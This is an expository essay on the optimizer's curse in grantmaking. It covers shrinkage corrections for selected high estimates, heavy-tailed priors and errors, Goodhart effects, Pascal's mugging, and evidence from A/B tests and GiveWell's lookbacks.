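The proof starts from the density of a normal estimate with a given true value μ, which changes with V at a proportional rate of (μ − V)/σ_V². Averaging this rate over the true values that could have produced V gives the slope of log f. The slope is therefore (posterior mean − V)/σ_V², and rearranging gives the formula. In the upper tail, higher estimates are rarer than lower ones, so the slope is negative and the correction is downward. If the true values are normally distributed, this formula gives the same result as the α formula.

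Geneticists use the formula to correct the apparent effects of gene variants. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes it as amazing that the method gives a posterior mean without any knowledge of the prior. However, the method needs a good estimate of f. Tan and colleagues describe fitting a smooth curve to the log density of the estimates, which works well in genetics because a study can supply many estimates. A funder with 30 proposals may have only two or three in the upper tail, where it needs the slope. The funder must also decide which past proposals belong in the same pool, a question that *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* discusses as "relevance". A pool of only funded grants will give a prior mean that is too high.

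Mudd and colleagues tested shrinkage on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice. They used the first result of each experiment to predict the second, and measured the average error in thousandths:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.280 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 1.121 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 |

Ordinary shrinkage reduced the error by 12%, and the hybrid method by 21%. The improvement in estimating the true effects was probably larger, because the repeat experiments were also noisy and no correction to the first result can remove that noise.

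The hybrid method uses a wider prior for experiments with large estimates, so extreme results hardly shrink. This suited Meta's data, in which ordinary shrinkage reduced the winners' estimates too much, but it could be dangerous for a funder of speculative grants. With a prior mean of zero, a prior spread of 100 and an error spread of 200, an estimate of 1,000 shrinks to 200 under the ordinary formula but only to about 860 under the hybrid one. The hybrid figure makes sense if huge true values are more common than huge mistakes. Meta can measure the noise in a randomised experiment, but a grantmaker guessing at the chance of a catastrophe can be much less sure that a huge estimate isn't a huge mistake.

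### When the order changes

If all the estimates have the same α and the same prior mean, shrinkage moves them closer together but keeps their order. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* concludes that the correction will usually change the budget rather than the choice. *Valuing Winners* supports this with simulations that compare treatments measured with equal precision. It recommends using the raw estimates to avoid a wrong choice, even though several corrections estimate the winner's value more accurately.

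Shrinking every estimate by the same proportion can still change which grants a funder makes if the funder has a funding bar. With an α of 0.8, a prior mean of zero and a bar of 150 lives per million dollars, an estimate of 180 shrinks to 144, so the grant no longer qualifies.

For the order to change, either the weights or the prior means must differ. Suppose that grants A and B have the same prior mean, that both estimates exceed it, and that B's estimate is the higher one. Shrinkage puts A ahead if

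(V_B − m)/(V_A − m) < α_A/α_B.

If grants A and B have the same prior mean but A's estimate has three times the weight of B's, B's estimate must be more than three times as far above that mean as A's for B to stay ahead after shrinking. If both estimates have the same weight α but A has a higher prior mean, A overtakes B when (1 − α) times A's advantage in prior mean is greater than α times B's lead in the original estimates.

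The commenters also give an example with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The labels on nine others are off by the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labelled 60 looks best, but all nine hold 45 coins, so whoever picks it gets five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box holds.

The right answer is harder to reach from the labels alone. The nine labels have a variance of 71.5 and the dice errors have a variance of 66.5, so subtraction leaves only 5 for real variation between the boxes. That gives an α of 0.07, which shrinks the label of 60 to about 49, just below the accurate box. The James–Stein formula gives an α of 0.30 for the same labels and shrinks the 60 to 52, just above the accurate box. Nine labels are too few to estimate α precisely enough to choose between the two boxes.

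### Grounded and speculative interventions

titotal's second simulation has a similar structure. It again has 30 interventions with a prior mean of zero and a prior spread of 100 lives, but only 15 of them are grounded, with an error spread of 50. The other 15 are speculative, with an error spread of 200. The speculative interventions are no better or worse on average, and their true values vary just as much. Yet a speculative one had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and the top grounded intervention saved nearly twice as many lives as the one with the highest estimate overall.

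We can check these results with the formula. The highest of 15 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. The grounded estimates have a standard deviation of 112, so the top one averages 194. The speculative estimates have a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224, so the top one averages 388, twice as high. But shrinking multiplies the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, so the top grounded intervention saves 155 lives on average, and the top speculative one saves 78.

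Numerical integration gives the averages for the two rules that choose from all 30 interventions:

| Rule | Average lives saved per million dollars |
|---|---|
| Fund the top speculative estimate | 78 |
| Fund the highest estimate of all | 89 |
| Fund the top grounded estimate | 155 |
| Fund the highest posterior mean | 157 |

titotal also found that choosing by posterior mean performs best. That rule picked a grounded intervention about 90% of the time and made the right choice between the two top candidates 75% of the time, compared with about 30% for the raw estimates. Measured in lives, however, it gains only about 1% over ignoring the speculative interventions altogether. In this set-up nearly all the benefit comes from not trusting the speculative estimates at face value, and a crude rule achieves that almost as well as Bayes' rule does.

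If a grounded estimate has a weight of 0.8 and a speculative one has a weight of 0.2, the speculative estimate must be four times as high to rank equally. titotal suggests as a rule of thumb that making the error spread ten times as large reduces the weight by a factor of 100. This is roughly right when the errors are already much wider than the prior, but otherwise it overstates the effect. For example, increasing the error spread from 50 to 500 reduces the weight from 0.8 to 0.04, a factor of about 21.

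The penalty depends on assuming that the true values of speculative interventions are no more spread out than those of grounded ones. If they are four times as spread out, with a prior spread of 400, then the ratio of the spread of true values to the spread of errors is the same for both groups. α is then 0.8 for both, and the penalty disappears. The top speculative intervention would save about 620 lives on average, four times as many as the top grounded one. titotal makes the same point about ratios with a factor of two.

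Speculative interventions can compete with grounded ones when their true values are about one and a half times as spread out, far less than fourfold. For a group of 15, the true value of the top choice exceeds the prior mean by an average of 1.74 × √α × the prior spread. With an error spread of 200, this reaches the grounded figure of 155 when the prior spread is about 150. The best-looking speculative intervention is then as good a bet as the best-looking grounded one, although its estimate should still get less than half the weight. The choice between the two kinds of grant can therefore depend on a modest difference in prior spread, which is hard to measure.

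Prior means also matter, and a precise estimate is not by itself a reason to choose an option. titotal gives the example of buying yourself an Xbox, which you can be extremely certain will save no lives.

### When the funder cannot tell which estimates are noisy

The funder in these calculations knows which interventions are speculative. Without that knowledge, it can take a very high estimate as a sign that the estimate is unreliable. If the labels are removed from titotal's 30 interventions, Bayes' rule gives both the chance that an estimate is speculative and the average true value behind it:

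| Estimate | Chance that it is speculative | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 56 |
| 225 | 70% | 86 |
| 340 | 94% | 80 |
| 500 | over 99% | 100 |

An intervention estimated at 340 lives is worth less on average than one estimated at 225. Few grounded estimates reach 340, so the funder should suspect a large error. At still higher estimates, almost all interventions are speculative, and their average value rises again, though slowly.

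Denrell and Liu (2012) described this effect in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. They showed that people with the very best results can have less ability on average than those just below them, if extreme results indicate that luck played a large part. A funder that looks only at the grants with the highest estimates may likewise pass over a group with good but lower estimates that are worth more.

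Setting a higher bar may not help. In titotal's mixed pool, raising the bar from 200 lives to 250 would exclude about a third of the interventions that had passed, but the average true value of the rest would stay at about 86. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens find a stronger version of this effect in a model where performance is skill plus noise: as selection continues, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and then fall. In titotal's pool, the posterior mean dips between estimates of 225 and 340 only because the pool mixes two kinds of estimate. Within each kind, the posterior mean rises steadily with the estimate, so a funder that can tell the two apart avoids the problem.

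## What changes when grant values span orders of magnitude?

A normal distribution describes grant values badly if the best grants do a thousand times as much good as a typical one. It also describes the errors badly when a model multiplies guesses together. A funder can deal with both problems by applying the α formula to the logarithms of the values. But the corrections are then much larger, and they depend on assumptions that hardly matter when values are close together.

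### Shrinkage by powers

Suppose that true values have a lognormal distribution with median M. Each estimate V is the true value multiplied by an independent lognormal error, which is as likely to be a given factor too high as the same factor too low. The logarithms of the true values and of the errors are both normal, so the posterior for the logarithm of the true value is normal too, with a mean of α × ln V + (1 − α) × ln M. The weight α comes from the same formula as before, with both spreads measured in orders of magnitude. Undoing the logarithms gives

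posterior median = V^α × M^(1 − α).

Suppose grants save a median of 10 lives per million dollars, and the prior and the estimation error each have a spread of half an order of magnitude, so α is 0.5. An estimate of 1,000 lives then has a posterior median of 100, and an estimate of 100,000 has a posterior median of 1,000. Multiplying the estimate by 100 raises the posterior median only tenfold, so the discount grows from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100. On the ordinary scale, an α of 0.5 never removes more than half of a positive estimate if the prior mean is zero or more.

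The optimizer's curse is larger when grant values span orders of magnitude. titotal's 30 interventions had an α of 0.8, and the top estimate was about 25% too high. With the same α on a log scale (a prior spread of one order of magnitude and an error spread of half an order), the highest of 30 estimates is typically too high by a factor of nearly three.

### The median and the mean

A funder that maximises expected value needs the posterior mean, which for a lognormal distribution is higher than the median. Let s be the error spread and τ the prior spread, both in natural logarithms (one order of magnitude is 2.3 natural-log units). The posterior variance is αs², and the mean exceeds the median by a factor of exp(half the variance):

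posterior mean = V^α × M^(1 − α) × exp(αs²/2).

For the estimate of 1,000 lives, this gives a posterior mean of about 139, compared with a posterior median of 100. If both spreads were a full order of magnitude, α would still be 0.5 and the posterior median would still be 100, but the posterior mean would be about 376. The greater uncertainty raises the funder's expected value because it includes a small chance of an enormous value.

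The formula has a simpler form. The prior mean m is M × exp(τ²/2), and (1 − α)τ² equals αs², so

posterior mean = V^α × m^(1 − α).

A funder should therefore lower estimates above the prior mean and raise those below it. With a prior spread of one order of magnitude, the prior mean is 14 times the median. A grant estimated to save 100 lives, ten times the median, is then below the mean. Under these assumptions, the funder should raise the estimate to about 119 lives, though I doubt many grantmakers would guess this.

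<br>

A commenter on *Making better estimates with scarce information* points out that people often turn a range into a single number by taking the geometric mean of its two ends. For a lognormal distribution, this gives the median, which is lower than the expected value. Suppose a grantmaker is 90% sure that a grant will save between 1 and 1,000 lives. The geometric mean is about 32, but the mean of the matching lognormal distribution is about 287, and two thirds of that mean comes from the 5% chance of saving more than 1,000 lives. The commenter accepts such results if the lognormal describes the right tail correctly, and otherwise suggests cutting the tail off. Cutting it off at 1,000 lives reduces the mean to about 98. The expected value therefore depends mostly on the shape of the tail above 1,000 lives, and the grantmaker's range gives almost no information about that shape.

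Errors that are symmetric in logarithms inflate the average estimate by a factor of exp(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the error in natural logarithms. This factor is 1.9 when the standard deviation is half an order of magnitude and 14 when it is a full order of magnitude. The formula for the posterior mean corrects both this bias and the effect of selection.

If the estimates are instead unbiased in ordinary units, a typical estimate is too low by a factor of exp(s²/2), and the funder should multiply it by that factor before shrinking it. Few funders can know which kind of estimate they have.

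### A power-law prior

The upper tail of a lognormal distribution thins out faster and faster as value rises. In a power-law distribution, the density is proportional to μ^(−a) above some floor, and each tenfold increase in value thins the tail by the same factor. If a = 2, grants worth at least ten times as much are a tenth as common, whether the starting point is 100 lives or 100,000.

To find the posterior, let x be the natural logarithm of the true value. In terms of x, the prior density is proportional to exp(−(a − 1)x). Multiplying by the probability of the estimate gives

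exp[−(a − 1)x − (ln V − x)²/(2s²)].

As with a normal prior, the posterior is a normal curve, and its peak is at x = ln V − (a − 1)s². The prior moves the whole curve down by a fixed distance without changing its width. Therefore

posterior median = V ÷ exp((a − 1)s²).

The discount is the same however large the estimate is. The posterior mean is higher than the median by a factor of exp(s²/2), so its discount is exp((a − 1.5)s²):

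| Prior exponent (a) | Error spread (orders of magnitude) | Discount to the median | Discount to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 11 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 200 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 14 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 40,000 | 2,800 |

The error spread has a large effect because the formula squares it inside an exponential. With a = 2, a grant has about a 12% chance of being worth at least its estimate when the error spread is half an order of magnitude, and about a 1% chance when it is a full order of magnitude.

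The choice between median and mean matters almost as much, and so does the kind of bias. If the estimates are unbiased in ordinary units, the discount to the mean falls to exp((a − 2)s²), which is no discount when a = 2. With that prior and an error spread of one order of magnitude, the right discount factor could be 200 for the median, 14 for the mean if the estimates are unbiased in logs, or 1 for the mean if they are unbiased in ordinary units.

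These discounts hold only when the estimate is well above the floor. With a = 2 and an error spread of one order of magnitude, the estimate needs to be at least 20,000 times the floor, because the posterior is centred 2.3 orders of magnitude below the estimate and extends a couple of orders further down. Closer to the floor, the prior rules out the lowest values, so the discount is smaller.

The shape of the prior strongly affects the choice between grounded and speculative grants. Suppose the error spread is half an order of magnitude for grounded estimates and one order for speculative ones. Under the power law with a = 2, a speculative estimate must be about 7 times as high as a grounded one to have the same posterior mean, whatever the size of the grounded estimate. Under the lognormal prior from the earlier example, with a median of 10 lives and a spread of half an order, it must be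 about 370 times as high if the grounded estimate is 1,000 lives, and nearly 12,000 times as high if the grounded estimate is 10,000.

### Which tail is heavier

A very high estimate means that either the grant's value or the estimation error is unusually large. Which is more likely depends on whether the prior or the error distribution has the heavier tail. Bruno de Finetti gave a simple example in 1961, in which heavy-tailed noise leads a Bayesian to discount outliers, and Philip Dawid studied the posterior expectation for very large observations in 1973. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews the theory that followed and notes that it does not yet cover models as complex as those in routine use.

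Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, model an imperfect measure used to make choices as the true value plus an independent error. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.) Suppose that the true value and the error are both normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and that the estimate is 10. An even split, with a true value of 5 and an error of 5, is then about 70 billion times as probable as a true value of 10 with no error, or a true value of 0 with an error of 10. If the densities are instead proportional to exp(−√|x|), the even split is less probable than either extreme, and a high estimate usually comes almost entirely from the true value or the error alone.

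Their follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves what happens to the average true value of the grants that pass as a funder raises its bar without limit. If the tail of the error is lighter than an exponential and true values have no upper limit, the average rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of the true values is sufficiently lighter, the average eventually falls back to that of all grants, so the funder does no better than picking at random.

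Grant errors multiply, so the comparison has to use logarithms. On that scale a lognormal distribution has a normal tail and a power law has an exponential one, which is heavier:

| True values | Errors | Effect of a very high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | Lognormal | The posterior keeps rising, but the discount grows |
| Power law | Lognormal | The posterior rises in step, with a constant discount |
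| Lognormal | Power law | The posterior levels off |

The last case reverses the one that produced the constant discount. Suppose overestimates by a factor of at least 100 are a tenth as common as those by a factor of at least 10, and the same ratio holds for each further tenfold increase. With a prior median of 10 lives and a prior spread of half an order of magnitude, the posterior median levels off at about 38 lives and the posterior mean at about 73 as the estimate grows. The funder would therefore reach essentially the same posterior from an estimate of a billion lives as from an estimate of a million. If true values and errors both follow power laws with the same exponent, the true value is about equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the floor and the estimate.

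An estimate can contain heavy-tailed errors even when its sampling noise is normal. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham 2024) gives the example of an A/B test, which shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users. A measured gain of 2%, give or take 1%, is persuasive, but a gain of 50% with the same margin probably means that someone set up the test wrongly. Errors from such mistakes have heavier tails than the true effects do. A grant model can contain similar mistakes, such as a wrong unit or a benefit counted twice. Cunningham also notes that when several heavy-tailed influences add up, an outlier usually has one large cause instead of many small ones. A grantmaker who sees an astonishing estimate should therefore look first for one badly wrong factor.

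Uncertainty about the size of the noise has a similar effect. In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman (2023) imagines health trials of interventions whose true quality is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The noise in each trial is also normal, but its standard deviation is unknown and has a lognormal distribution with a median of about 2. Expected quality peaks at 0.57, for a measured result of about 2.8, and declines for anything higher, because a higher result suggests only that the trial was noisier. In titotal's mixture of two known noise levels, by contrast, expected value recovered after dipping.

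One commenter replies that the best real interventions may be ten standard deviations above the mean, which would make normally distributed noise negligible. Neyman answers that the standard error might grow in proportion to the effect, so it could also have a power-law tail. The commenter's argument is stronger for interventions tested in large trials with well-measured errors, while Neyman's is stronger for speculative grants, whose estimates are guesses with unmeasured errors.

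These results also assume that the errors are independent of the true values. Thomas and Kwa apply them to a problem similar to grantmaking, in which a person rates research plans for making AI safe and the plans with the highest ratings win. A reviewer of their post objects that a cleverly manipulative plan would mislead the rater in a way that does not resemble random noise. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that independent errors can never make selection worse than a random choice, but dependent errors can, even if the estimates are unbiased at every true value.

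Reducing errors only for grants far from the average can also do harm. Another commenter supposes that true values are normal with a standard deviation of one, and that errors have a standard deviation of two for grants within one standard deviation of the average and are zero for all others. If errors had the same spread for every grant, raising the bar for funding would keep selecting better grants on average. Here, the highest estimates nearly all belong to mediocre grants with large positive errors, because exceptional grants have no errors to raise their estimates. As the bar rises, the average true value of the selected grants levels off at one standard deviation above the mean, though the commenter puts it at zero.

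### Fat tails in search-engine experiments

The best-measured example of a heavy-tailed prior comes from software. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analysed about 1,500 experiments on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and estimated that the true effects of new ideas have power-law tails so heavy that their variance is infinite. *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes their finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains.

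*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) shows that under a fat-tailed prior, larger estimates shrink by a smaller proportion. The errors in a typical Bing experiment are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.022%, and the prior tail corresponds to an a of about 2.3. The paper's thresholds for adopting an idea imply that a measured gain of 0.054% shrinks by about 80%, to 0.01%, while a gain of 0.081% shrinks by less than 40%, to 0.05%. A gain of 0.15% would shrink by only about 6%. The proportion falls because the error has a fixed size, which matters less as the estimate grows. A normal prior would shrink all three by the same proportion, apart from a small adjustment for the prior mean.

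The tail also affects how a company should divide its users among experiments. Suppose it tests each idea on n users and adopts only ideas whose results are many standard errors above zero. The smallest effect it can reliably detect is then proportional to 1/√n. If effects have a density proportional to δ^(−a), the total value of effects above a threshold c is proportional to c^(2 − a). Setting c to the smallest detectable effect makes this value proportional to n^((a − 2)/2). When a is below 4, doubling the users in a small experiment less than doubles its value, so the company gains more from many small experiments than from a few large ones. With Bing's tail, doubling the users in each experiment adds only about 11%, whereas testing twice as many ideas doubles the total. With thinner tails, a small experiment is too imprecise to change the company's decision, and the company does better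 to concentrate its users on a few ideas. The published version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), keeps this conclusion.

The evidence from Bing applies only partly to grants. Azevedo and colleagues warn that faulty experiments can make a prior look heavy-tailed, and they chose their data to limit this problem. They also warn against extending the estimates to settings as different as anti-poverty programmes. A funder of speculative projects may well have a prior as heavy-tailed as Bing's, but its estimates don't have normal errors of known size, as Bing's do. Bing's high estimates need little shrinkage only because of those errors.

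### Pascal's mugger

Very small probabilities of very large benefits are an extreme case for these formulas. In Nick Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an immense reward. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story as a dialogue between Pascal and his friend Arnauld. The mugger offered 10^18 days of happy life, and Pascal put the probability that he was honest at 10^−16, so the offer had an expected value of 100 days. Pascal valued the wallet at one day. Arnauld asks whether Pascal should plan to accept such offers in future, given that he may misjudge the probabilities.

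In a simple case, half of all muggers have a 10^−16 probability of being honest and half have a 10^−20 probability. Pascal can't tell them apart, so he guesses at random which probability applies. Whatever he guesses, the average probability is about 5 × 10^−17. Each mugger offers a reward with an expected value of 1.5 days, calculated from Pascal's guess. If Pascal guesses high, the offer's true expected value is about 0.75 days, and he should refuse it. If he guesses low, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much to reach 1.5 days, and the true expected value is about 7,500 days.

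Pascal objects that someone who knows his guesses are worthless should ignore them. Arnauld therefore moves to a case in which the guesses carry some information. The prior for the true probability is centred on 10^−16 with a spread of two orders of magnitude, and Pascal's errors have a spread of three orders. Both are normal on the scale of log odds, which for tiny probabilities is almost the same as the logarithm of the probability. The lognormal formula gives an α of 0.31 and the following corrections (the dialogue prints different factors, which do not match its assumptions):

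| Pascal's estimate | Posterior mean | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−20 | 9 × 10^−15 | Up about 900,000-fold |
| 10^−16 | 1.5 × 10^−13 | Up about 1,500-fold |
| 10^−12 | 2.6 × 10^−12 | Up 2.6-fold |
| 10^−10 | 1.1 × 10^−11 | Down 9-fold |

The correction lowers only estimates above the prior mean, which is about 4 × 10^−12. That mean is some 40,000 times the median because a prior this wide gives a little weight to much higher probabilities. The estimate for Pascal's original offer is below the mean, so the correction makes the offer look better.

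Pascal concludes that he should refuse muggers who seem unusually honest and accept those who seem unusually dishonest. This odd result follows from how the muggers set their offers. When Pascal's estimate of a mugger's honesty is lower, the mugger promises more, and the posterior probability falls by less than the promise rises. If every mugger offered the same reward, Pascal would still do best with the one who seemed most honest. Likewise, a funder should raise a surprisingly low estimate without moving that grant ahead of others with the same prior and error spread.

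Allowing for error does not protect Pascal from all such offers, although Arnauld had hoped it would. The discount for any given estimate is finite, so a large enough promise will exceed it. He separates this theoretical problem from the practical one of choosing between bed nets, which have well-understood benefits, and a speculative project with a tiny chance of a huge benefit. There, no mugger can keep raising the offer, so a finite discount may be enough to change the decision.

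The dialogue ends with Arnauld asking how sure Pascal is about his utilities, which the model treats as free of error. If the estimate of the whole benefit had a power-law error and the prior were lognormal, the posterior estimate would level off as the promises grew. A mugger could then gain nothing by promising more, and Pascal could keep his wallet as long as that level was below what the wallet was worth to him.

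## Has the overstatement been measured in real decisions?

Measuring the optimizer's curse requires a second estimate of the chosen option, made with data that wasn't used to choose it. Online companies can get one within weeks, but charitable funders rarely get one. The two estimates can also differ for reasons other than selection. The first may have been optimistic, someone may have published only the good results, or circumstances may have changed in between.

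### Features launched after A/B tests

A company that runs A/B tests usually launches the features that do well, then adds up their measured gains to see what a team has achieved. Lee and Shen (2018) encountered the bias in this total at the home-rental company Airbnb and address it in *Winner's Curse*. A company can check the total with a holdout group, a random set of users who keep the old product while everyone else gets the new features. The difference between the groups shows the combined effect of everything launched.

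The size of the bias follows from the normal curve. Suppose that a feature's true effect is θ, its test has a standard error of σ, and the company launches it if the measured effect exceeds c standard errors. On average, the test's error then adds

σ × φ(c − θ/σ)

to the total, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. If a company tests 100 useless features with a standard error of 1% each, it will launch two or three of them at the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors. Their measured gains will add up to 5.8% on average, while a holdout group would show no gain. The formula also shows that features right at the cut-off add the most to the bias, 0.4σ per test.

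*Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), from Amazon, warns that companies which compare product groups by these totals can significantly overstate the groups' impact and misallocate resources. A group that runs many noisy tests gets credit for random error in its results. A funder that compares its programmes by the summed estimates of their grants has the same problem.

Randomisation removes the experimenters' optimism from these estimates, and a company that keeps records of every test has no publication bias. But selection may not be the only cause of a gap between the total and the holdout result. Two features may also do less together than the sum of what each does alone, or users may lose interest once a feature is no longer new. A cleaner check is to split each test's users at random, choose the winners from one half and measure them in the other. Both halves used the same product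 at the same time, so only selection can make the winners look better, on average, in the first half than in the second.

### The best of several trials

The JOBSTART demonstration, a randomised trial of job training for high-school dropouts in the United States, found a large and statistically significant effect on earnings at one of its 13 sites and small, insignificant effects at the other 12. Even if the training had had no effect at any site, there would have been a 28% chance of a significant gain at one or more of them, and the highest estimate would have been 1.7 standard errors too high on average.

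The US government later paid for other sites to copy the successful programme, and a second randomised evaluation found no lasting gain in earnings overall. The original trial reported all 13 sites, so publication bias is a less obvious explanation than selection. But the new sites had different staff and job markets, and some did not copy the programme closely, so we can't tell from the second trial how much of the first result was luck.

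In *Inference on Winners*, the economists Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey correct a winner's estimate without using a prior. Their conditional method considers only the results in which the same option would have won, and finds the true value that would put the observed estimate in the middle of them. Suppose there are two options, each estimate has an error spread of one, and the winner's estimate is 3:

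| Runner-up's estimate | Winner's corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 | −3.8 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction, but the last figure is absurd. Confidence intervals calculated this way can also become extremely wide when the winner and runner-up have similar results. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that, under this method, the winner counts as effective at the 10% level only if its p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong from a useless option) is less than a tenth of the runner-up's.

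Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid method, which keeps the estimate within a range wide enough to cover all the options at once. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that the hybrid interval stays slightly wider than the ordinary one, even when the winner is far ahead. Splitting the data avoids both problems, but the analyst picks the winner from less data and so is more likely to pick a worse option.

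Megastudies, which test many behavioural interventions at once, sometimes shrink the winner's estimate with the James–Stein formula. This only predicts how much the raw estimate overstates the effect, and testing the prediction takes another trial. *A megastudy of text-based nudges encouraging patients to get vaccinated at an upcoming doctor's appointment* (Milkman et al., 2021) tested 19 messages on 47,306 patients. The best one told patients that a flu shot was reserved for them. In *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman et al., 2022), a similar message ranked first of 22. This suggests that the first winner really was effective, but the settings differ too much to measure the overstatement by comparing the two effects.

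### GiveWell's lookbacks

The best evidence from a funder comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations mainly to global health programmes. It measures value in multiples of the good done by giving the same amount of cash to poor households. Since 2025 it has published "lookbacks", which compare a grant's original estimate with a new one based on what happened afterwards.

GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers two grants in Nigeria. GiveWell had predicted that a $17 million grant for small cash payments to parents who get their children vaccinated would prevent 4,300 deaths. It now estimates 7,900, mainly because the cost per child was $20 instead of $40. The other grant was for vitamin A supplements. The part spent in the first two years will prevent about 450 deaths, while the original assumptions implied 2,200. New data showed less vitamin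 A deficiency than GiveWell had assumed, and more children who would have received supplements without the grant.

In a later review, GiveWell (2026) looked back at five programmes that help governments deliver health services, four of which had an original estimate. With two other grants, for chlorine dispensers and fortified flour, this gives eight comparisons:

| Programme | Estimate at the time of the grant | Later estimate |
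|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements, Nigeria | 24× | 2× to 11× |
| Syphilis tests, Liberia | 14× | 12× |
| Iron and folic acid supplements, India | 12× | 8× |
| Malaria vaccine rollout, three African countries | 12× | 14× |
| Cash incentives for vaccination, Nigeria | 11× | 25× |
| Chlorine dispensers, three African countries | 7× | 5× |
| Fortified flour, India | 5× | 12× |
| Pneumonia treatment, Tanzania | 5× | 9× |

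On average, these grants did as well as originally estimated. If we count vitamin A as 5×, in line with the fall in deaths prevented, both columns add up to 90×. But the four grants with the highest original estimates fell from a total of 62× to 39×, while the other four rose from 28× to 51×. Regression to the mean predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak because vitamin A accounts for most of the fall and the cash incentives for most of the rise.

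One possible reason the grants did not fall short of their estimates on average is that GiveWell lowers doubtful inputs before it makes a decision, which may have removed some of the overstatement. Another is that it made some grants for reasons other than their estimates. In 2021, for example, it expected the flour programme to become good enough if it kept growing. When a funder supports a grant despite a low estimate, it is not selecting for positive errors in that estimate.

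The choice of grants to review could also affect the result. GiveWell picked its first two partly because they were large and could inform upcoming decisions. It chose the five government programmes because they were the first of their kind it had funded, which makes them a fairer sample. Four of the five had original estimates, and these totalled 43× both before and after the review.

### What the lookbacks measure

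Part of the change in these estimates came from later events rather than errors in the original analysis. For instance, the Nigerian currency lost value, which helped make the cash incentives cheaper in dollars. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a webinar about the lookbacks, GiveWell staff distinguish shocks they could have foreseen from those they could not. They count the pandemic as unforeseeable, and a presidential election that delayed the malaria vaccine in Kenya as foreseeable. Only a foreseeable shock shows that the original estimate differed from the grant's true value.

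GiveWell's model can also change. *From ~5x Cash to ~16x Cash* (Senanayake 2026) is the flour charity's own account of its rise from 5× to 12×. The charity spent 69% of its budget and reached at least 28% more people than planned. But GiveWell had also added benefits that the 2021 model left out, such as fewer deaths among newborns. A survey also found that people ate 132 grams of flour a day instead of 191, so the same amount of flour now counted as reaching 45% more people, each of whom got less iron.

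The result of a lookback can depend heavily on who collects the data, as it did for the grant of about $65 million for chlorine dispensers. GiveWell's *Lookback* reports that, according to the charity's own monitoring, the number of users was 109% of the forecast. After a separate survey in Kenya found far fewer users, GiveWell reduced this to 79% and the grant's value to 5×. An independent survey in Uganda and Malawi then led to a much larger cut, and GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* puts the number of users at roughly 2 million instead of 5 million. If the value falls in proportion, the grant was worth between 2× and 3×.

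With the charity's data alone, GiveWell would have recorded this grant as a success. The monitoring staff had judged chlorine levels by matching water samples to a colour wheel, which leaves room for wishful readings. They had also probably not always followed the rules for choosing households. These biases would exist without any selection, but they also make selection worse, because a charity with flattering data is more likely to be funded.

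Most lookbacks test only part of the model. For the government programmes, GiveWell updated the costs and the number of people reached, but not assumptions such as the effect of deworming on adult income. An error in one of those assumptions affects the old and new estimates equally, so comparing them wouldn't show it. Even the number of people reached can be hard to establish. In India, the charity's surveys showed the share of children getting full iron supplementation rising from 28% to 61%, while government figures showed a rise from 57% to 74%.

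GiveWell tested the effect of malaria nets on deaths in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where campaigns reached provinces at different times. Researchers compared children born just before a campaign with those born just after. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* reports that the campaigns reduced the risk of death by around a quarter, and staff concluded that the grant was about as good as expected or slightly better. GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* gives a smaller estimate, with mortality 16% lower for children born in the year after a campaign and a 95% confidence interval running from a reduction of about a third to a slight increase. GiveWell's model implies a fall of at most about 14%, so the result fits the model, but it would also fit an effect half as large.

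The later estimates also contain mistakes. Twelve days after publishing the first lookbacks, GiveWell found an error in its estimate of the deaths prevented by all its funding for the vaccination incentives. The error had lowered the estimate from about 45,000 to 27,000.

No lookback covers a grant that GiveWell rejected. Staff recall that the vaccination incentives programme was close to the funding bar when they first considered it. If they had turned it down, they would probably never have learned that their estimate was too low. A funder that keeps its estimates for rejected grants can still use Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's method to separate the overstatement caused by selection from that caused by optimism.

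### Do people allow for selection?

The curse would do less harm if grantmakers instinctively discounted high estimates, but experiments suggest that most people don't discount them enough. In an experiment that Thaler describes, Bazerman and Samuelson asked business students to estimate the value of jars of coins worth $8 each and to bid for them. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so selecting the highest bids more than offset the students' large underestimate.

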